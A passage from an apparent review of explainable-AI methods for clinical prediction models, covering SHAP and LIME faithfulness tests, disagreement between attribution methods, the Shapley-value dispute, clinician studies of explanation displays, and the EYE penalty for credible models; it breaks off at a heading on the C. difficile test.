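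The ranking also combines three neural networks of very different quality. TabTransformer and ResNet had AUCs of 0.781 and 0.773, but TabNet had only 0.558, which means it predicted who would test positive little better than guessing. Because part of the ranking describes TabNet, a hospital would learn more from a ranking for TabTransformer alone.

Rare features present another difficulty. In the same study's predictions of readmission, death and length of stay, diagnosis codes for CPE typically ranked below 650th out of about 1,000. Pham and colleagues put this down to the small number of cases. When a method averages attributions over all patients, a code that almost nobody has will rank low even if it greatly changes the prediction for the few who have it.

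### Turning attributions into prose

A table of attributions is hard for a busy doctor to read, so developers have started using large language models to rewrite it as a paragraph. A separate model makes the prediction, and the language model receives it in a prompt with the attributions and instructions on what to write. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, the prompt also includes figures for the whole patient group, such as the share who returned within 30 days (26.6%), so that the text can compare the patient with others.

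Developers disagree on how much the generated text should include. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a language model instructed not to write diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal claims. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, envisages a summary of which features raise the risk "and what adjustments follow". The language model would then be giving treatment advice based on attributions, which cannot support it. The review does call for safeguards, including a record of the SHAP value behind each statement.

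How often the prose misstates the attributions depends heavily on which language model writes it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about 100 loan applicants, 100 employees, 100 school pupils and 100 law students. Each text had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each text, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP table. In a manual check of 100 texts, the extraction was fully correct for 94.

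| Language model | Correct feature value | Correct direction | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A wrong direction is the most serious error, because it means describing a feature as raising the risk when it lowered it. Each text covers three features, so even the best figure means that up to about 4% of texts contain such an error. For GPT-4o mini, the share must be at least 29%.

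In 86% of the cases where a text got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, one to five years of experience lowered the predicted chance of leaving in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 texts, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability. Some texts also cited a pupil's poor health as a reason, although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used health.

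An earlier paper, *How good is my story?* (2024), suggests the same cause. It gave language models altered SHAP tables, some of which made little sense. The models made the most errors on a pupil's past failures, and the errors tended to replace the altered direction with the more intuitive one. The paper attributes this to language models correcting statements that seem unreasonable.

This tendency is dangerous in medicine. Suppose a SHAP table shows that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of death. That odd entry would alert a doctor to the fault in the model. If a language model "corrected" it and wrote that asthma raised the risk, the doctor would see nothing to question. None of these experiments used a hospital's own model, so it is unknown how often this would happen on a ward.

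*NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical texts mentioned features that carried 94% of the total attribution. This kind of check would miss a text that mentions every important feature but reverses the direction of one.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested a way to correct errors in written explanations of SHAP values. They used five datasets, including one on diabetes and one on stroke. They found errors in 31 of the 100 texts that DeepSeek-V3 wrote in the worst of four runs. Eight of the 20 stroke texts and five of the 20 diabetes texts had errors, most often in the order of feature importance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then extracted the claims from each text, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the texts with errors. By the system's own count, two rewrites reduced the number of texts with errors from 30 to 3.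 When He and Martens added a step to make the prose flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

This check compares the text only with the SHAP table, which He and Martens assume describes the model correctly. A hospital could also put the feature names and numbers into fixed sentences without using a language model. The text would be stiffer, but a correctly written template can't reverse the direction of a feature, as a language model might when the direction looks wrong.

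## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A generated text that matches its SHAP table exactly can still mislead the reader if the table misdescribes the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their paper is about models that process language, but the definition applies to any model.

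### What faithfulness covers

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, even if the model is wrong about the disease or the prediction is inaccurate. The pneumonia model from the 1990s gave asthmatics a lower risk of death, so "asthma lowered this patient's score" is a faithful explanation of its output, although it would mislead anyone deciding on treatment. Saying that asthma raised her score would agree with medical knowledge but be unfaithful. A faithful explanation may be most useful when the prediction is wrong, because it can show the doctor where the error came from.

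Stability means that similar patients, or repeated runs on the same patient, get similar explanations. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, as when a display gives "age" as the reason for every score and is usually wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some researchers use stability as a test of faithfulness, assuming that a model handles similar patients in similar ways. That assumption fails for a model with a cut-off at age 75, which treats patients of 74 and 75 differently, so faithful explanations for the two should differ. Instability is still a useful warning. If LIME lists different top features on two runs for the same patient, its random sample of altered records was probably too small.

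An explanation is correct if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it includes everything that matters to the output. The six terms that Caruana and colleagues listed for one readmission patient were correct but incomplete, because they left out most of what had raised the score. Some papers use "complete" more narrowly, to mean that the attributions add up to the prediction. SHAP values always do, even when they don't show an interaction between two features.

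Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. They also warn against using the quality of people's decisions as evidence of faithfulness. In their example, a display highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

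Explanations from supposedly interpretable models also need to be checked for faithfulness. Researchers had treated attention weights, which indicate how much some neural networks draw on each part of their input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The weights of a logistic regression are safer to use as an explanation because they fully define the model.

### Comparing a surrogate with the model

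If the explanation is a surrogate, an analyst can run it and the black box on the same patients and count how often their outputs agree. Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity. It can be very misleading when the black box flags few patients.

If a model flags 9 patients in 100, a surrogate that flags nobody agrees with it on the other 91. The surrogate's fidelity is therefore 91%, but it explains none of the flags. The table compares this surrogate with a second one that flags 12 patients, 6 of whom the model also flagged.

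| | Surrogate that flags nobody | Surrogate that flags 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 100 patients | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement on the 9 the model flagged | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Agreement on the 91 it did not flag | 91 of 91 | 85 of 91 |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0 | 0.52 |

Only the second surrogate could help a doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a patient. An analyst should therefore report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged patients, and preferably for each important patient group.

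A surrogate can match the model's prediction for every patient and still be unfaithful. In an earlier example, a model used only whether the patient took an antibiotic, and the records showed a pharmacist's review for exactly the patients who did. A surrogate that used only the review would match the model on every patient, but it would be using a feature that the model ignores. The analyst could detect this by changing one of the two entries and not the other, which means testing on records unlike any in the hospital.

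A list of attributions doesn't produce predictions that can be compared with the model's. Instead, researchers can show people a patient's record with the explanation and ask them to guess the model's output. A wrong guess may be due to the explanation or to how the person interpreted it.

### Removing, retraining, randomizing and planting

Another test is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. If it hardly changes, the explanation probably ranks the wrong features highest. The analyst can also keep only the top features. If the prediction stays about the same, those features are enough to produce it.

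The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose a model predicts a 9% risk for anyone who takes an antibiotic or has had *C. difficile* before, and 2% for everyone else. A patient has both factors, and the explanation names only the antibiotic. When the analyst removes the antibiotic, the score stays at 9% because of the earlier infection, so the explanation seems wrong. When she keeps only the antibiotic, the score is also 9%, so the explanation seems right. The explanation is correct but incomplete, and the analyst needs both versions to see that.

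As with SHAP, she also has to decide what to put in place of a removed laboratory value. In the pneumonia data, a zero marks patients whose doctors saw no need for the test, so it would not be neutral. An average value can make the patient's combination of values unrealistic.

Retraining avoids the problem of strange records. The analyst deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains the model again and measures how much accuracy it loses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that many users of explanations have no access to the underlying model. Those users cannot run this test. The test also examines a different model from the one in use. When the developers of the invented pneumonia model deleted asthma and retrained it, the new model used inhaler use in place of much of the information asthma had provided. Accuracy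 fell only slightly, which would suggest that asthma had hardly mattered, although the original model had relied on it.

An analyst can also replace the model's learned weights with random ones, or retrain it on shuffled outcomes, and generate the explanations again. The new explanations should be very different. If they still list earlier infection and age as the main reasons, they reflect general medical knowledge or the layout of the record. This test catches only explanations that depend very little on the model. An explanation that changes completely could still have been wrong about the original model.

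The most direct test is to plant a known answer and check whether the explanation recovers it. Liu and Yang did this by planting flaws in their stroke models. Researchers can also create artificial records in which they know which features affect the outcome, but they must then check that the trained model uses those features. If they plant an effect of asthma and the model learns to rely on inhaler use instead, a faithful explanation will fail the test. With real patients, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a method that recovers simple planted rules may fail on a hospital's more complicated model.

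### When methods disagree

A hospital that runs LIME and SHAP on the same patient may get two different lists of important features. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods gave different top features, a different order of features or opposite directions of effect for the same feature. All but one thought the numbers assigned to features were not comparable between methods.

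The researchers then compared six methods on models trained with four datasets. One dataset recorded seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, along with the risk level assigned by COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. The other four used the gradient, or slope, of the model's output. For the neural network trained on the defendant data, in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. With seven features, the researchers could compute SHAP's values exactly, so poor sampling cannot explain its disagreements with the other methods.

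The top five features overlapped more, but this is weak evidence of agreement because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. On news articles, where the features were words, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. When LIME and KernelSHAP divided images into the same regions, they agreed much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order).

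Krishna and colleagues also had about 25 researchers and engineers choose between conflicting explanations of the model for defendants. They picked KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In a third of their reasons, they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said the explanation matched their intuition, which is a reason to find it plausible. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

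Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, conclude from results like these that at least some of the explanations must be incorrect. Defenders' main reply is that the methods measure different things, so two conflicting lists can both be right. In an invented model, each year of age adds 0.02 to the log-odds and each day of fever adds 0.5. For an 80-year-old on her first day of fever, the plain gradient ranks fever first, because another day of fever would raise the log-odds more than another year of age would. A method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value ranks age first, because her 80 years add 1.6 to the log-odds and the fever adds only 0.5.

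The results for the defendants fit this reply fairly well. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby records. Gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies gradients by the size of a change in the feature. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. But the reply does not cover every case, because LIME's numbers also depend on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user's question rarely determines. A doctor also needs to know which question her display answers. Krishna's participants knew far more about these methods than most doctors do, yet they often chose between methods by habit or intuition.

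*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that its developer can control how much explanation methods disagree about it. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because the methods can all be wrong.

### What an attribution leaves open

A doctor who sees "blood pressure: +2 points" will probably assume that a higher pressure would have given a higher score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not generally support this inference.

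In a model whose only feature is blood pressure, SHAP attributes the whole difference between a patient's risk and the average risk to blood pressure. If her risk is 5% and the average is 3%, the attribution is +2 percentage points. On a U-shaped risk curve, the attribution is the same whether her pressure is on the left side, where a slightly higher pressure would lower her risk, or on the right, where it would raise it. A patient whose risk equals the average gets an attribution of zero, even if a small change in pressure would change her risk sharply.

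The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference and which treats a feature on its own when the model has no interactions. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. If the type of model is flexible enough, as even moderately sized neural networks are, then for any decision rule

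sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where both are worst-case values over all the models that the user needs to tell apart. A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin also reaches a total of 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that the corresponding entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

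This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular hospital's model. It does not apply to linear models such as the Michigan logistic regression. But researchers have built models whose post hoc explanations hide what the models rely on.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test records from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict the direction and size of these changes from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images.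 None of the datasets contained patient records, so it is unclear how far these results apply to clinical models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model to answer it. If a doctor wants to know whether a higher blood pressure would raise the score, the software can enter several higher values and show the results. The number of runs needed depends on how many features change together. Suppose a 5% change in the inputs could alter the output by more than 1%, and the output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Detecting that change with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features checked jointly, but only five for a single feature. This guarantee does not cover boosted trees, because their output jumps at each cut-off, but an analyst can still test a tree model at as many values as she likes.

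Attributions to single features can also fail when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can happen even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can work in those cases. For the Michigan model, a group attribution would give one number to a drug's code, ingredient and class together.

### The dispute over Shapley values

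Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a different objection to Shapley values. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take, and call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to none of these sets. They argue that an irrelevant feature should get an importance of zero, and show that Shapley values often give such features a nonzero importance.

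One of their examples, with clinical labels added, is an invented model that flags patients on an antibiotic if they have had *C. difficile* before, and patients not on an antibiotic if they have had a long stay. The model does not flag a patient who is on an antibiotic, has never had *C. difficile* and has had a long stay. The antibiotic and the lack of an earlier infection guarantee this result, regardless of the length of her stay.

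Suppose that all eight combinations of the three features are equally common. The model flags half of them, so its average output is 0.5. The patient's output is 0, and the Shapley formula divides the difference as follows.

| Feature of the patient | Shapley value | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| On an antibiotic | −0.25 | Yes |
| No earlier infection | −0.375 | Yes |
| Long stay | +0.125 | No |

A doctor reading the attributions would think that the long stay had counted towards a flag. The irrelevant feature has the smallest value in this example, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one has the largest. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

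*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the obvious defence that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. The +0.125 is correct as a description of the model. Someone who did not know whether the patient was on an antibiotic would be right to think a flag more likely after learning of her long stay, and the Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge. The critics answer that they can construct models where a feature of "paramount importance" gets a value of zero while a useless one gets the largest value, and that users read these numbers as a ranking of importance.

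Both sides are right about the mathematics. But a doctor who asks why the model did not flag a patient already has the patient's whole record, so the doctor's question is closer to the critics' question than to the one SHAP addresses. SHAP may be more useful to an analyst who wants to know which information tends to raise or lower the scores.

The critics have since moved towards repairing Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping them and redefining the scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Shapley values depend on the function *v*(*S*), so one way to redefine the scores is to choose a different *v*. For example, *v* could be 1 if the known features are enough to guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the table above, the antibiotic and the lack of an earlier infection would then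 get 0.5 each, and the long stay would get zero. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* says that its new definition avoids all the known bad cases, and that changes to existing software can remove some of the problems with almost no loss of speed.

It is still unclear how often the problem matters in practice, because the published counterexamples are mostly small logical functions. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that research on faithfulness relied too heavily on counterexamples. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so someone can always find a case where it fails. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and deciding whether that is good enough for the purpose.

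### Tests on clinical models

Brankovic and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to check explanations against hospital records. The models they used predicted whether an adult on an Australian hospital ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, based on features including vital signs, age and length of stay. The hospital had recorded which measurement triggered each alert, so for every correctly predicted alert, the researchers checked whether the top feature in the explanation matched that measurement.

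Researchers explained an XGBoost model with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Deep Taylor Decomposition works backwards through the network and divides the output among the inputs.

| | Top feature matched the trigger | Top feature was administrative, such as length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network with SHAP | 69% | 13% |
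| Neural network with Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

The study compared the explanations with what happened to the patients rather than with how the model worked, so its results do not show that SHAP is unfaithful to XGBoost about half of the time. Length of stay can never trigger an alert, so if XGBoost relied mainly on it, a faithful explanation would name it and count as a mismatch. When the researchers left out the cases with an administrative top feature, the match was between 75% and 80% for all three, so most of the gap in the table comes from how often each explanation put an administrative feature first.

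Across the methods, the top feature was the same for 84% of patients, but the top two matched for only 20% and the top three for less than 3%. For a second set of models, which predicted children's readmission to hospital, the top feature matched in 55% of cases and the top two in less than 1%. These comparisons include explanations of different models, which may use different features, so disagreement does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Vital signs also tend to change together, so one list may name oxygen saturation and another breathing rate when both reflect the same lung failure.

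A model's explanations can also get better or worse while its accuracy stays the same. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* that adding personal attributes such as age and race to a model can make its explanations do better on removal tests for some groups and worse for others, even when every prediction stays as good as before.

Cornelis and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model that predicts perfectly from chest X-ray findings. After developers add the white blood cell count, the model is no more accurate, but the explanation divides the importance between the two features. They consider this explanation worse because removing one feature now changes the prediction less. But if the new model uses both features, the explanation may be just as faithful as before, and its lower score reflects a weakness of removal tests when features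 duplicate each other.

They also tested the idea on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with a neural network that predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days. The table shows how many percentage points the results changed by when they added age and race.

| Group | Patients | Change in accuracy | Change in how often removing the top features altered the prediction |
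|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 | +5.6 |

For younger non-white patients, the model became less accurate, while its explanations did better on the removal test. The opposite happened for older white patients. These differences may be due to chance. Cornelis and colleagues calculated that no statistical test on this dataset could reliably detect a benefit of 0.2 percentage points in every group. In the worst case, any test would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

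When the model predicted the length of stay in days, there was no such barrier to testing accuracy or the effect of removing the top features. Accuracy improved in all four groups of test patients, but the score for removing the top features fell in both groups over 45, a decline that a hospital checking only accuracy would have missed.

An average over all patients can hide such differences between groups. Cornelis and colleagues describe a scenario from earlier work in which the explanations for men show that a model relies on a misleading feature, while those for women list sensible clinical signs instead. Doctors would then override the model's errors for men and accept them for women. A hospital has to test faithfulness separately for each group to find out whether this is happening, and it may not have enough records to tell in a group as small as the 696 younger non-white patients.

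## What makes an explanation convincing to experts

A doctor on a ward can compare a model's explanation with what she knows about the disease and the patient, but she can't test it by retraining the model or planting a known answer in it. She will probably believe the explanation if it fits what she knows. An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

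How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. An infection-control analyst who knows that laxatives lead to more testing might accept "laxative" as a reason for a high *C. difficile* score. A doctor thinking about what causes the infection might find the same reason absurd.

An explanation can fail to convince experts because they can't interpret it or because it contradicts what they believe. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) gives the example of a correct explanation that consists of long lists of numbers nobody can interpret. The Michigan model's full table of 8,070 weights would be one. A doctor can learn more from an explanation that is easy to read but contradicts what they believe.

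### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

Suppose a model gives two patients a high *C. difficile* risk. Patient A's score is high mainly because she takes a broad-spectrum antibiotic. Patient B's score is high mainly because he takes a laxative, which raises the score because patients on laxatives had more tests in the model's training records. He also takes an antibiotic, but the model gives it almost no weight.

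| Patient | Model's main reason | Reason on the display | Faithful? | Plausible to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Antibiotic | Antibiotic | Yes | Yes |
| B | Laxative | Laxative | Yes | No |
| B | Laxative | Antibiotic | No | Yes |
| B | Laxative | Normal blood calcium | No | No |

The most dangerous display wrongly gives patient B's antibiotic as the reason. It looks just like patient A's and passes the only check the doctor can make. She may change a drug that hardly affected the score. The display also gives her no reason to consider the laxative, which might be a harmless cause of his loose stools, so if the score is wrong, the error is harder to find.

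If a method simply listed whichever well-known risk factors a patient had, doctors would find it equally convincing for correct and incorrect scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues found a similar problem in language models that turn SHAP tables into prose. Some reversed a feature's effect so that the explanation made more sense.

The faithful display for patient B is less convincing but more useful. "Laxative" looks wrong, so the doctor may ask about it, and the developers may then discover that the model has partly learned who gets tested. A strange factor can also be a real finding, as it would be if a drug that nobody had linked to *C. difficile* did cause infections. But most strange factors are not real findings, as Liu and Yang found with their stroke models, so someone has to test such a factor before believing it.

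The explanation "normal blood calcium" is neither faithful nor plausible, and a doctor will probably dismiss it. This keeps her from believing a false reason, but she may also dismiss a correct risk score.

### What clinicians and caseworkers ask for

Much of what experts say they want from an explanation is plausibility. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine in Toronto. Each clinician considered an imaginary system that had produced a surprising result. Intensive care clinicians considered an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient about whom they had no such worry, and emergency clinicians considered a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

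The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They all wanted to know which clinically relevant features the model used, and wanted those features to agree with current medical evidence. One senior emergency doctor said that if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

An explanation can give clinicians the justification they asked for without accurately describing how the model reached its prediction. For example, a recent antibiotic course and an earlier infection can be good grounds for isolating a patient, even if the model's risk score depended on neither.

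The clinicians also wanted to know when to rely on the model. They would accept a model that was sometimes inaccurate if they knew where it fell short, for instance when it lacked part of the patient's history. They wanted a measure of how certain each prediction was, and in intensive care they wanted to see the change in the patient that had led to it. They expected to keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. They thought examples of similar past patients could help with a diagnosis but would take too long to use in an emergency. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that highlighting age doesn't help if the care is the same at every age, even if age strongly affects the model's prediction.

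Most of these ten people already knew about machine learning in medicine, and they were discussing systems that did not exist. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, used a real model, a random forest that predicted deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh with an AUC of 0.94. In three focus groups, 21 nurses and doctors discussed five designs for displaying the model's SHAP values.

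The participants used the displays to compare the most influential factors with their own knowledge and decide whether the prediction seemed reasonable. Factors that agreed with clinical knowledge made the model more credible to them, while counterintuitive factors, outliers and data errors made it less so.

This is sometimes a good check. In one example, a high predicted risk came from a low score on the coma scale, but the patient was sedated and had received a paralysing drug. Such a patient can't respond normally, so the low score was no sign of brain injury, and the participants were right to discount it. But the same check would miss a wrong explanation that listed sensible factors.

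Nurses preferred a display with a simple, fixed layout that would alert them to changes and help them justify calling a doctor, while doctors wanted to explore the data and decide which patients to see first. Both groups preferred percentages to odds, and a single bar for all blood pressure features rather than a bar for each. They also wanted to see the baseline risk, since a predicted risk of 40% is more worrying if the usual risk is 2%. Many used the graphs of raw measurements to look for errors, which is a better test of a prediction than whether its factors sound familiar.

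Barda and colleagues also heard many requests for clinical context, such as which treatments the patient was receiving. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) addresses a similar need in type 2 diabetes by studying how to add material from authoritative medical sources that the prediction model did not use. This material could help a doctor decide what to do, but it could also make a display more convincing without making it describe the model more accurately. A hospital that adds it should mark which parts of the display come from the model.

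*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work outside medicine, with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners decide which reports of child abuse the county should investigate. The county was introducing a linear model with 461 features that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The screeners see the result as a score from 1 to 20.

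The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. A team spends five to ten minutes on each case, much of it identifying and weighing the factors that make abuse more or less likely. The researchers later built five displays to accompany the score. From interviews and a user study, they concluded that the most useful was a list of how much each factor had raised or lowered the child's score.

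The list resembles what the screeners already do, which probably helps explain why it suited them. Because the model is linear, the list can also be faithful to the model. But the resemblance could mislead a team about what the score covers. The screeners discussed things like a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children. The model's features include ages, past referrals and court involvement, and it predicts removal from home, which is not the same as abuse. A team could therefore agree with every factor on the list while judging something other than the likelihood of removal.

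### How data scientists read misleading charts

Data scientists can also accept an explanation too easily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had an additive model with its curves, and the others had boosted trees with SHAP charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. This made the predictions jump at 38.

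Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem, and on average they found 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38, commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and then decided that it made sense.

The jump at age 38 was implausible, but it was faithful to the model, which did treat people of that age differently. It should have led the participants to the fault in the data, but an odd explanation exposes an error only to readers who question it, and most of the participants did not.

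The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, so they had noticed something. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready for use than not.

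The written answers suggest how this happened. One participant who saw rearranged charts described a college-educated, married person in a full-time job and concluded that a high income "makes actual sense". People could tell a story like that about almost any set of familiar features. Most participants also did not know what the charts measured. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the other charts. About half did not understand the axes at all.

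People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. Participants with more machine-learning experience were less willing to put the model into use. Kaur and colleagues studied an exercise with no consequences, and a doctor responsible for a patient may look more carefully, but she will usually have less time than the 44 minutes the average participant spent on the survey.

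### Equally accurate models with different risk factors

If experts trust familiar factors, developers could try to train a model that actually uses them, so that its explanations are both plausible and faithful. This is often possible because there is rarely a single best model for the data. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that a feature can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another.

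In an earlier example, the records showed a pharmacist's review for exactly the patients who were taking an antibiotic. Suppose a logistic regression on those records has to add 2 to the log-odds for these patients. It can put the whole weight on the antibiotic, put it all on the review, or give each a weight of 1. Each patient in the records gets the same score from all three models, so testing accuracy on the records can't distinguish them. A doctor would find the model that uses only the antibiotic sensible and the one that uses only the review strange.

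The choice matters once the hospital changes its routine. If pharmacists start to review every patient, a model with all the weight on the review will add 2 to the predicted log-odds for patients who take no antibiotic, multiplying their predicted odds by more than seven. A model with all the weight on the antibiotic will be unaffected. This is a better reason to use familiar risk factors than the fact that doctors like them, but it holds only if the familiar factor has the more lasting connection with the disease.

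During training, the choice between such models depends on the penalty on the weights. The Michigan and Boston developers used the L2 penalty on squared weights, which would split the 2 evenly. Another common penalty, the LASSO, adds up the absolute values of the weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which gives a shorter model, but here the total is 2 for every split, so the choice is arbitrary. Neither penalty takes doctors' knowledge into account.

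### Credible models and the EYE penalty

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty meant to produce credible models. The University of Michigan team included some of the people behind the *C. difficile* models. They call a model credible if a person can read it, its reasons agree at least partly with established knowledge, and it predicts about as well as competing models.

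They define this more precisely for linear models. Experts first list known risk factors. Within any group of correlated features that helps predict the outcome, a credible model should give weight to the listed features and to few or none of the others. If a group doesn't help, the model should drop all its features, even listed ones. The model should also perform about as well as linear models trained with other penalties.

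With an L2 penalty on the listed features and a LASSO penalty on the rest, which feature gets more weight would depend on how large the weights are, because squares grow faster than absolute values. In the example, if the two parts count equally, the total penalty is lowest when the antibiotic gets a weight of 1 and the review gets everything above that. When the weights total 4, the review gets 3.

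The EYE penalty ("expert yielded estimates") avoids this problem. If θⱼ is the weight of feature *j*, the penalty is

EYE(θ) = *U* + √(*U*² + *K*)

where *U* is the sum of |θⱼ| over the features that are not on the list and *K* is the sum of θⱼ² over those that are. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of this penalty. Doubling all the weights doubles the penalty, so the preference for listed features no longer depends on the size of the weights.

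The table compares the penalties when the antibiotic is on the experts' list and the review is not.

| Weight of antibiotic | Weight of review | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of sizes (LASSO) | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |

The EYE penalty is lowest when the antibiotic has all the weight, but moving 0.1 of the weight to the review raises it only from 2 to about 2.003. Some of the weight can therefore shift to the review if the two features are not quite identical and the review predicts slightly better. Wang and colleagues chose the formula to favour the listed feature without pushing its weight above what the data support.

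If both features are on the list, EYE divides the weight evenly between them. In the Michigan data, it would still split a listed drug's effect among the drug's code, ingredient and class, so a pharmacist would have to add up the weights. If neither feature is on the list, EYE behaves like the LASSO, and the choice between them is again arbitrary.

### The test on *C. difficile*

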